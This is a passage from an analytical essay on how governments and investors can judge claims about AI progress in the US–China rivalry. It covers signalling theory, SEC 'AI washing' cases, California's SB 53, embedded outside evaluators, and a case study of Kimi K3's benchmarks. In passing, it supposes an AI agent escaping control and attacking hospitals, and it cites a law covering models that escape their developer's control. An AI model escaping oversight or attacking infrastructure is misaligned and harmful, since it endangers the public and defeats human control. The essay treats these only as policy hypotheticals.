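Even on those terms, he was probably too generous. He put GLM-5.2 "just a tick below Opus 4.8" and level with GPT-5.5. It did rank fifth on Artificial Analysis's general index and second on a website-building ranking. But the following month, CAISI assessed it as about six months behind overall. That would make it comparable to American models from around December 2025, which are older than both models he named.

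Suppose that if the Chinese model had caught up, a campaigner against regulation would say so 80 percent of the time, and that if it were six months behind, the campaigner would still say it had caught up 60 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. An official who would lose her job if China caught up might make the same claim 40 percent of the time if the model had caught up and 5 percent of the time if it were six months behind. That ratio is 8, so the claim would be much stronger evidence coming from her.

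Sacks later drew a similar lesson from a CAISI report. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused him of using the moment to promote American primacy and minimal regulation, though he did not doubt the report. Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that regulation was the reason.

Sacks had said that Washington must not slow American companies because China had caught up. By November, Bessent was saying that those companies had a substantial lead and Washington must help them keep it. The two officials reached much the same conclusion from opposite premises. An official who would support the same policy whichever country was ahead has little reason to be careful when saying which country is ahead.

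### When governments act on their words

Observers learn more from a statement once the government spends money or gives something up because of it. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

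Companies that rent out chips are likely to lose some of their Chinese customers because of the rule, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to it. The rule is fair evidence that the administration thinks rented chips are helping Chinese developers. It also suggests that officials consider the American lead less secure than they make it sound. But the administration was under pressure that week over a chip-smuggling investigation, so it had a domestic reason to look strict.

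Chinese purchases are informative too. Bessent said there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip that China may buy under licence. If Chinese companies were desperate for chips and free to order them, they would order more, so either they have found alternatives or their government is steering them towards Chinese chips. Nvidia's accounts can help confirm that orders are low, but low orders do not establish Bessent's claim that China is many years behind.

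### Talking in private

A leader who speaks in private has no audience at home to punish her for bluffing, but a rival might still believe her. Anne Sartori argued in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that a state tells the truth so that others will believe it later. In her account, a state will even admit that it does not care enough about an issue to fight, and lose the point, to keep its credibility for more important issues.

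Suppose a state gains 5 points immediately from a bluff, and being believed is worth 3 points in each later dispute. If opponents catch half of all bluffs and ignore a caught bluffer's statements in the next five disputes, the state loses an average of 7.5 points per bluff and is better off being honest. If they catch only a fifth of bluffs, the average loss falls to 3 points, which is less than the state gains by bluffing.

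Sartori uses this idea to explain why Washington dismissed China's warnings about Korea in 1950. China had earlier threatened to take Taiwan and had not done it, so it looked like a state that bluffed. Slantchev's explanation, that China hid its army, is compatible with hers, because a reputation for bluffing would have made the small visible force look even less alarming.

Robert Trager described a different mechanism in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010). A private threat can turn the other state into an enemy, which may then arm itself or look for allies. A state that cares little about an issue won't run that risk, so a threat is evidence that the state making it cares a lot.

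Both mechanisms convey resolve better than capability. In Sartori's, opponents discover a bluff when they call it and the state does not fight. A government that exaggerates what its secret model can do may never face such a test. In Trager's, a private warning that "our model can disable your air defences" would alarm the rival and make it repair its networks. The same warning from a government with no such model would provoke the same reaction, so it shows mainly that the sender takes the dispute seriously.

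### The US–China dialogue on AI

The official AI talks that the United States and China began in September 2026 give some idea of how well these theories fit. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set up a dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

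So one exchange took place before the leaders announced the arrangement, but it is unclear whether the November one did. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet. The spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* ("When will the US–China AI dialogue first meet?"). On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said there had been talks "at a technical level" but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

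On 24 November, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the next round as due that month. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue to begin"), reported that the two sides had scheduled it for the 27th. By that date, there was no public confirmation that the meeting had gone ahead.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general. Xi says there that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide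 over life and death"), on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

This is a promise, so in principle an audience could punish a leader for breaking it. But voters can't see whether a human or a machine chose a target, and foreign observers would also struggle to tell. The two governments also describe the promise differently, which would make it easier for either to deny having broken it.

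The incident channel fits Sartori's theory better. The two governments expect to keep talking, and Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Alerts can also often be checked. If Beijing warns that a Chinese company's AI agent has escaped and is attacking American hospitals, the hospitals can look for it. If Beijing says nothing and investigators later trace an attack to that company, Washington will give less weight to Beijing's next reassurance.

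That depends on officials using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. There is no public record of an alert yet.

The US-China dialogue seems less suited to assessing claims about strength. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that its purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. If each side learned how the other tests its models, it could interpret the other's published results better. But neither government has much reason to tell the other truthfully what its best secret cyber model can do, and neither could easily detect a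 lie.

### How far do audience costs reach?

Audience costs may give some weight to public threats about chips or AI weapons, and a little to targets due while the leader is in office. They give almost none to a general claim to be ahead, because nobody can show it is false.

No published study appears to have tested audience costs directly on leaders' claims about AI. The main experiments used scenarios about invasions and military threats, and Nyhan and colleagues asked about crime and jobs. A researcher could tell all participants that an independent test had found their country's best model a year behind a rival's. One group would read that the president had never mentioned the subject, a second that she had said "we lead the world in AI", and a third that she had promised to win that test by December. Comparing approval in the first two groups would show how much she lost by boasting,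 and comparing the first and third would show how much she lost by missing a target. On the evidence so far, she would probably lose more by missing the target.

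## Can law and outside evaluators make false claims costly?

Courts and regulators can punish a company for a false boast about AI, though voters seldom punish a leader for one. A penalty deters a false claim when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from being believed.

Suppose a developer would make an extra $50 million by claiming that its model can do something it can't, and that the fine for lying is $200 million. If a regulator has an even chance of finding out, the developer expects to pay $100 million and does better to tell the truth. If the chance is 2 percent, it expects to pay only $4 million, so the lie is worth $46 million on average. The fine would have to exceed $2.5 billion to deter the developer. Even a fine that large would not deter a start-up with $80 million in the bank, because it can't lose more than it has.

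Raising the chance of detection is therefore often more useful than raising the fine. Most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company, so detection depends on employees or on outsiders with a right to inspect it. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Miles Brundage proposed paying people anywhere in the world to report false assurances that an AI project is harmless. One of his examples is a laboratory that deceives its auditors by choosing which model to show them. If such rewards raised the chance of detection from 2 to 40 percent, the $200 million fine would cost the lying developer $80 million on average, and lying would no longer be profitable.

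### Companies that exaggerated their use of AI

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and investment advice, calls false claims about using AI "AI washing". In March 2024 it settled AI-washing charges against two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which neither admitted nor denied its findings (SEC, 2024). The SEC brought two more cases in 2025, against the restaurant-technology company Presto Automation and the founder of Nate, a shopping app.

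| Case | The claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have the AI it described | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |
| Presto, January 2025 | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | No fine |
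| Nate's founder, April 2025 | AI completed customers' purchases | Workers overseas completed them by hand | Prosecutors also brought fraud charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison |

Delphia's case shows that a small penalty can fail to deter false claims even when detection is likely. The SEC can inspect a registered adviser's records. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers*, Delphia admitted during an SEC examination in 2021 that it had no such algorithm, and corrected some of its statements. It then made new false claims, including in a 2022 press release.

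These cases were also fairly easy to prove, because the question was whether the software did the work at all. It would be much harder to prove that a company with a good model had lied about how good it was.

### What a share offering adds

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement describing its business. If the final version contains a false statement that matters to investors, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also have to pay unless they can show that they investigated properly, so they have a reason to question the company's claims before anyone buys.

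Anthropic made its registration statement public on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it is 335 pages long. OpenAI would face the same liability for its prospectus if it sold shares in this way.

Compensating investors is not enough to deter a lie. Suppose a false claim lets a company raise an extra $5 billion, and investors can recover that amount if they discover the lie. If they have an even chance of discovering it, the company expects to repay $2.5 billion and keep the rest. Deterrence therefore also requires fines, and prison for executives who lie deliberately.

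The law also works better on specific claims than on vague ones. American courts often dismiss general praise as "puffery", which no sensible investor would rely on, so "the world's most capable model" is fairly safe to say. Anthropic's IPO filing reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the company's accounts could prove that figure false. The revenue is also indirect evidence of capability, because businesses are unlikely to keep spending that much on models that don't work.

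The warnings in the filing are weaker evidence, because investors can sue a company for leaving out an important risk but will rarely sue it for listing too many. Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but CBS News cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays the danger down to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Both descriptions may be right, since lawyers want the company to mention every risk and investors prefer a calm tone.

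### What California's law covers

While securities law protects investors, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is meant to protect the public from the most dangerous models. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and must not make false statements about whether they follow it.

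The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

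This provision doesn't cover most of the claims that rivals care about. A developer could lie about its training cost, the chips it used, its score on a mathematics test or its lead over China without violating it. The provision would clearly cover a false assurance that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. It may also cover exaggerated danger, because the wording does not distinguish between overstating a risk and understating it. A company that falsely claimed to have a model capable of attacking power grids by itself might therefore break the law, although no court appears to have decided such a case.

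The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Developers below the revenue threshold are subject to the ban but not to the fine. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day, or roughly $1 million every 16 minutes. If the fine were the only penalty for lying, it would not deter a lie worth more than $1 million to the developer, even if detection were certain.

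Amendments weakened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Without the exemption, a developer that honestly misjudged its model could be fined, so the safest course would be to say as little as possible. But the exemption also gives a dishonest developer a defence, since the attorney general would have to rebut the company's claim that it believed what it said.

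SB 53 does make detection more likely. Large developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, so officials may learn about a model before the public does. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general. However, it offers them no reward like the one Brundage suggested.

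Independent audits would help more, because an auditor who can compare a company's public statements with its internal test results is much more likely to notice a lie than an official who reads only what the company sends. California's legislature dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis. Illinois's SB 315 includes one that starts in 2028. How much audits deter false claims will still depend on the penalty and on which statements the auditor has to check.

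### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic offered outsiders this kind of access without waiting for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

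Anthropic's published reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). This is the problem of hidden attempts again, and published reports alone are not enough to solve it. An evaluator who can see all the company's tests can tell whether it has published only the convenient results.

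The companies were less open in negotiations than in public. In mid-October Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Then on 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models.

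Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, even unfavourable ones, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR had worse terms when it tested Sol, because it needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

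Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one part of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. "Independently reviewed by outside experts" could describe either arrangement, so an observer should find out which applies before giving the phrase any weight.

In May 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, a survey about how people used the model had too small a sample and provided little information about the overall risk. This is good evidence that METR will publish bad news. METR has more to lose now, though, because Anthropic chose it and could presumably end the arrangement.

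Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its examiners or send them home. If Anthropic removed METR shortly before a critical report, outsiders would probably notice and suspect it was hiding the findings, so it has some reason not to.

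Outside evaluators can't fine anyone, so they mainly help by detecting false claims. If METR reported that an Anthropic model could not do what the prospectus said it could, investors would have the evidence they needed to sue. But METR studies risk, so it might contradict a false claim about a cyber weapon and have no reason to check one about mathematics.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described OpenAI's version as a promise. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation on advanced AI should include embedded evaluators. A legal duty would make it harder for a company to remove evaluators who found something embarrassing.

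### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding".

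No company will pay a fine for ignoring the US AI accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no standard testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The auditors report to the company's own board, and a rival government may never see their findings. METR's right to publish makes its arrangement with Anthropic much more useful to outsiders, although that arrangement is also voluntary.

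The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. A company that falsely tells investors it has carried out all four steps may be liable for misleading them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes text saying that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Until that happens, signing the accord is about as easy for a careless company as for a careful one, so the signature doesn't help an observer tell them apart.

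### What a rival government can believe

These penalties apply only to companies that American authorities or courts can reach. California's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company whose staff and assets are all in China. Z.ai sold its shares in Hong Kong, where the law also punishes false statements to investors. But officials in Washington may doubt that Hong Kong's authorities would punish a Chinese company for exaggerating China's progress.

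Beijing can have the same doubt about American regulators. Private lawsuits should reassure it somewhat more, because investors who have lost money can sue without the government's permission.

The law helps least with claims about military capability. SB 53 lets developers remove information from their published documents to protect national security, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. A Chinese analyst who fully trusted an American developer's safety report could still learn nothing from it about a model the developer had adapted for the Pentagon.

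No court punishes a state for boasting, so Khrushchev could not be sued for what he claimed about Soviet missiles. In the 1980s, the Pentagon planned to fake hits in missile-defence tests. Congressional investigators described the plan a decade later, but they had no power to fine anyone for it.

Governments have sometimes let their rivals inspect them. Brundage points to on-site inspections under nuclear treaties, and to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. He thinks militaries may eventually test one another's AI systems, but that this would need "stronger foundations than we have today". A government might also refuse such tests because it wants its rival to keep fearing a weapon that doesn't work.

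## How should several signals be weighed together?

A new model usually arrives with a boast, a set of benchmark scores and, a little later, some outside tests. An analyst has to combine them, although some may rest on the same facts. One procedure has five steps:

1. State the exact claim, including the task, the date and the rival for comparison. "Ahead in AI" is too vague to assess.
2. List what the sender gains if people believe the claim, and do the same for anyone who repeats it.
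3. Estimate the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, asking in particular how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.
4. Remove duplicates, meaning evidence that tells you nothing beyond what you have already counted.
5. Multiply the starting odds by the ratios that remain.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A government wants to know whether a foreign laboratory is within three months of the frontier, meaning its best model is at least as good as the world's best model of three months ago. Similar laboratories have been that close about a quarter of the time, so the government starts at odds of 1 to 3.

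| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader boasts about the laboratory | 84% | 80% | 1.05 | 26% |
| The laboratory reports excellent scores | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 34% |
| Outsiders test the released weights and get excellent scores | 60% | 10% | 6 | 76% |

Together the three ratios turn odds of 1 to 3 into 3.15 to 1, or a probability of about 76 percent. The outside tests account for most of the increase, because a laboratory that was further behind would seldom pass them.

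Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. If the outsiders just reran the laboratory's own benchmarks, the laboratory's report of the same scores adds nothing to their results, so its ratio falls from 1.5 to 1. The odds are then 2.1 to 1, a probability of about 68 percent. If the outsiders had written new questions, the laboratory's scores might still add a little evidence.

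Counting the same evidence many times can distort an estimate much more. If ten newspapers print the laboratory's scores and an analyst gives each article a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her estimate rises from 25 percent to 95 percent, even though the last nine articles added no new evidence.

Even governments, which have far more resources than a newspaper reader, have made this mistake. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that four sources had described Iraq's mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that virtually all of the intelligence on the laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who was lying. Another of the four was a defector whom American intelligence had already labelled a fabricator.

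People double count even when they know exactly where their information comes from. Suppose four independent estimates of a quantity are 10, 20, 20 and 20, which average 17.5. A reader sees the first estimate, plus three reports that each average it with one of the others, so her numbers are 10, 15, 15 and 15. She could work out the original estimates, but if she averages the numbers she sees, she gets 13.75. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann gave people a task like this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), and many failed to correct for the overlap.

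### What did people claim about Kimi K3?

Beijing-based Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Moonshot said that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on coding and other tests, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). CAISI had published results for GPT-5.5 on 1 May, so a model that only just beat it in mid-July would be at least two and a half months behind. The day after the launch, Axios went much further than Moonshot had, declaring that China had erased America's lead.

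Moonshot had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* cites a report that the company had told investors it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months. Its admission that two American models were better is therefore easier to believe than its claim to have beaten the others.

Moonshot also promised at launch to publish the model's weights by 27 July, and it did so that day (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Because outsiders would be able to check Moonshot's scores within eleven days, the scores deserved somewhat more trust from the start.

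The licence does not undermine that evidence, because a laboratory can still test the model. The newsletter roo reports that the licence limits commercial use by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue. The hardware is a bigger obstacle, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 high-end AI chips, according to R&D World's *China’s Kimi K3 comes close to Fable benchmarks*. Most outsiders would have to rent access from a hosting company, though they could choose one that Moonshot doesn't control.

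### What did the tests show?

Axios relied heavily on the first place that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took for web-page design on Arena, where visitors vote. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports this result alongside a much worse one in mathematics. A week after the launch, the British and American government institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

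| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's web-design ranking | 1,679 | 1,631 for Fable 5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | About 39% | Close to 90% for some |
| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that the model used to run its own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the best at hacking |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average progress | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 for the best at hacking |

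A lead of 48 points on Arena means that visitors can be expected to prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. That supports the claim that K3 was excellent at designing web pages, but it cannot support the broader claim that China had caught up in AI. The other three rows are evidence against that broader claim.

The government test is good evidence about hacking but weak evidence about anything else. The institutes called it preliminary. They ran it before Moonshot released the weights, and K3's hosting limited which tests they could use. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. But the gap is too wide to blame on a few unlucky attempts. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, on both of the institutes' tests, and it finished the network attack once in ten attempts.

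General rankings fit Moonshot's own description better than Axios's. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September. K3 fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models, so calling it "one of the three best models in the world" was fair in July but false two months later.

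Much of the coverage of K3 was repetition. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* gives the same two rankings because it is the same Associated Press story. Moonshot claimed that K3 turned computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, which cites Moonshot's blog, only repeat that one company's claim.

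### Do analysts' opinions count as evidence?

Mowshowitz thought in July that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably about six. He expected it to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks, and pointed out that Moonshot had reported K3's scores at maximum effort. He was less sure than usual because few people had been able to try the model. Clark (2026) praised K3's scores in *Import AI 465* but noticed "some brittleness". Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. By contrast, Shen (2026) reports in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks".

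These opinions are mostly interpretations of the same benchmarks and the same few days of use. An analyst who has already counted the benchmark results should not multiply by another ratio for Mowshowitz's doubts about them, though his argument may be a good reason to change the ratio for the benchmarks. Suspicions of distillation don't bear on what K3 can do.

The evidence strongly supports the claims that K3 was the best open-weight model when Moonshot released it and that it was near the frontier in some kinds of coding. It counts heavily against the claim that K3 had matched the best American models in hacking or advanced mathematics. Whether K3 was within three months of the frontier overall depends on how much weight each subject deserves. Most estimates put earlier Chinese models four to eight months behind the frontier, so an analyst should have doubted the three-month claim from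 the start, and these mixed results are not enough to remove that doubt.

K3's successor shows how quickly such a judgment can go out of date. In October, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3 scored only 13 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of carrying out long tasks on a computer. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further, scored 67 percent. K3's low score was accurate, but it would have been a poor guide to what Moonshot could build by the autumn. Franzen also mentions allegations about paid influencers. If Moonshot did pay for praise, that praise adds no independent evidence for the company's own claim.

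### How do receivers go wrong?

Quek's experiments suggested that people respond more to how large a cost looks than to whether a bluffer would have accepted it. Receivers also differ in which evidence they notice. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence services judged an adversary's intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the United States facing the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency, and the same rivalry during Ronald Reagan's second term.

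She found that leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings with the other side's leaders. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's military forces, which they had the staff and expertise to count. Reagan, for example, came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev partly by talking to him, while American intelligence analysts gave more weight to the Soviet arsenal.

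Her cases are about intentions, but AI could easily divide a government in the same way. A president may remember a startling demonstration or a dinner with a chief executive, while the intelligence agencies count chips and data centres. Each would be neglecting some of the evidence. They could usefully compare what they had looked at before arguing about conclusions.

The psychological evidence on vividness is mixed. Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett (1977) found that face-to-face comments from a few students influenced other students' course choices more than average ratings from a much larger group did. But Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the research in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) and found that most laboratory studies had failed to show that vivid information was more persuasive. Vivid events may influence politics more by crowding out other news than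 by each being especially convincing.

Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every six months, and each one is three months behind the frontier at launch. Just before the next launch, the laboratory's best model is nine months behind. People who pay attention only on launch days will repeatedly hear that the laboratory has caught up by six months, although the gap at each launch is the same. Mowshowitz describes this pattern in reactions to Chinese models and lists ten occasions between DeepSeek's R1 and K3 that could have set off another panic.

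### Which mistake costs more?

American analysts overestimated the Soviet Union during the missile gap, but a decade earlier they had underestimated it. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, a CIA memorandum gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

Overestimating a rival's AI can lead a government to waste money, skip safety tests or provoke the race it fears. After K3's launch, David Sacks argued that state regulation and approval of models before release were "how you lose the AI race". If K3 was further behind than he thought, giving up those precautions would have benefited the country less. Underestimating a rival can leave hospitals and power companies unprepared for attacks that its models make possible.

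The right response therefore depends on how bad each error would be as well as on the probability. In the example of the invented laboratory, suppose repairing vulnerable networks costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100 if the laboratory is near the frontier. Repairs are then worth making at any probability above 20 percent, so the decision is the same whether the analyst's estimate is 76 percent or 68 percent.

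A crash programme to build more powerful models might be different. Suppose the government gains 50 from it if the laboratory is near the frontier, but loses 150 through wasted money and neglected safety if not. The programme is worthwhile only if the probability that the laboratory is near the frontier is above 75 percent. At 76 percent the government gains about 2 on average, and at 68 percent it loses about 15. Counting the same scores twice, which raises the estimate from 68 to 76 percent, would therefore be enough to make the government start the programme.

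### Aren't the ratios just guesses?

The estimate that a leader behind in AI would boast 80 percent of the time is a guess. Critics can fairly object that multiplying guesses produces another guess that looks like a measurement, and that an analyst can choose ratios to reach the answer they want.

Giving odds in words instead of numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The colleagues who agreed to that phrase hadn't noticed that they meant very different things by it. When Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, later asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from about 20 percent to about 80 percent.

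There is also some evidence that numerical probabilities carry information that vaguer terms lose. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, studied more than 800,000 forecasts of political events. Rounding the forecasts into a few broad categories, like those behind words such as "likely", made them less accurate. But events soon settled the questions those forecasters answered. An analyst judging a secret model may never learn whether she was right, so she has less chance to improve.

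Ranges are a reasonable compromise. In the invented example, if the ratio for outside tests could be anywhere from 2 to 10 and the duplicate scores are left out, the final estimate runs from about 41 to 78 percent. Changing the ratio for the leader's boast from 1 to 1.1 moves the estimate by only about two points. The analyst should admit that she is quite uncertain and spend her time finding out how good the tests were.

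Stating the assumptions also shows two analysts where they disagree. If one starts at odds of 1 to 3 and the other at 1 to 9, the same evidence takes the first to 68 percent and the second to 41 percent. They already agree about the tests, so to resolve their disagreement they need to look at how far behind similar laboratories have been in the past.
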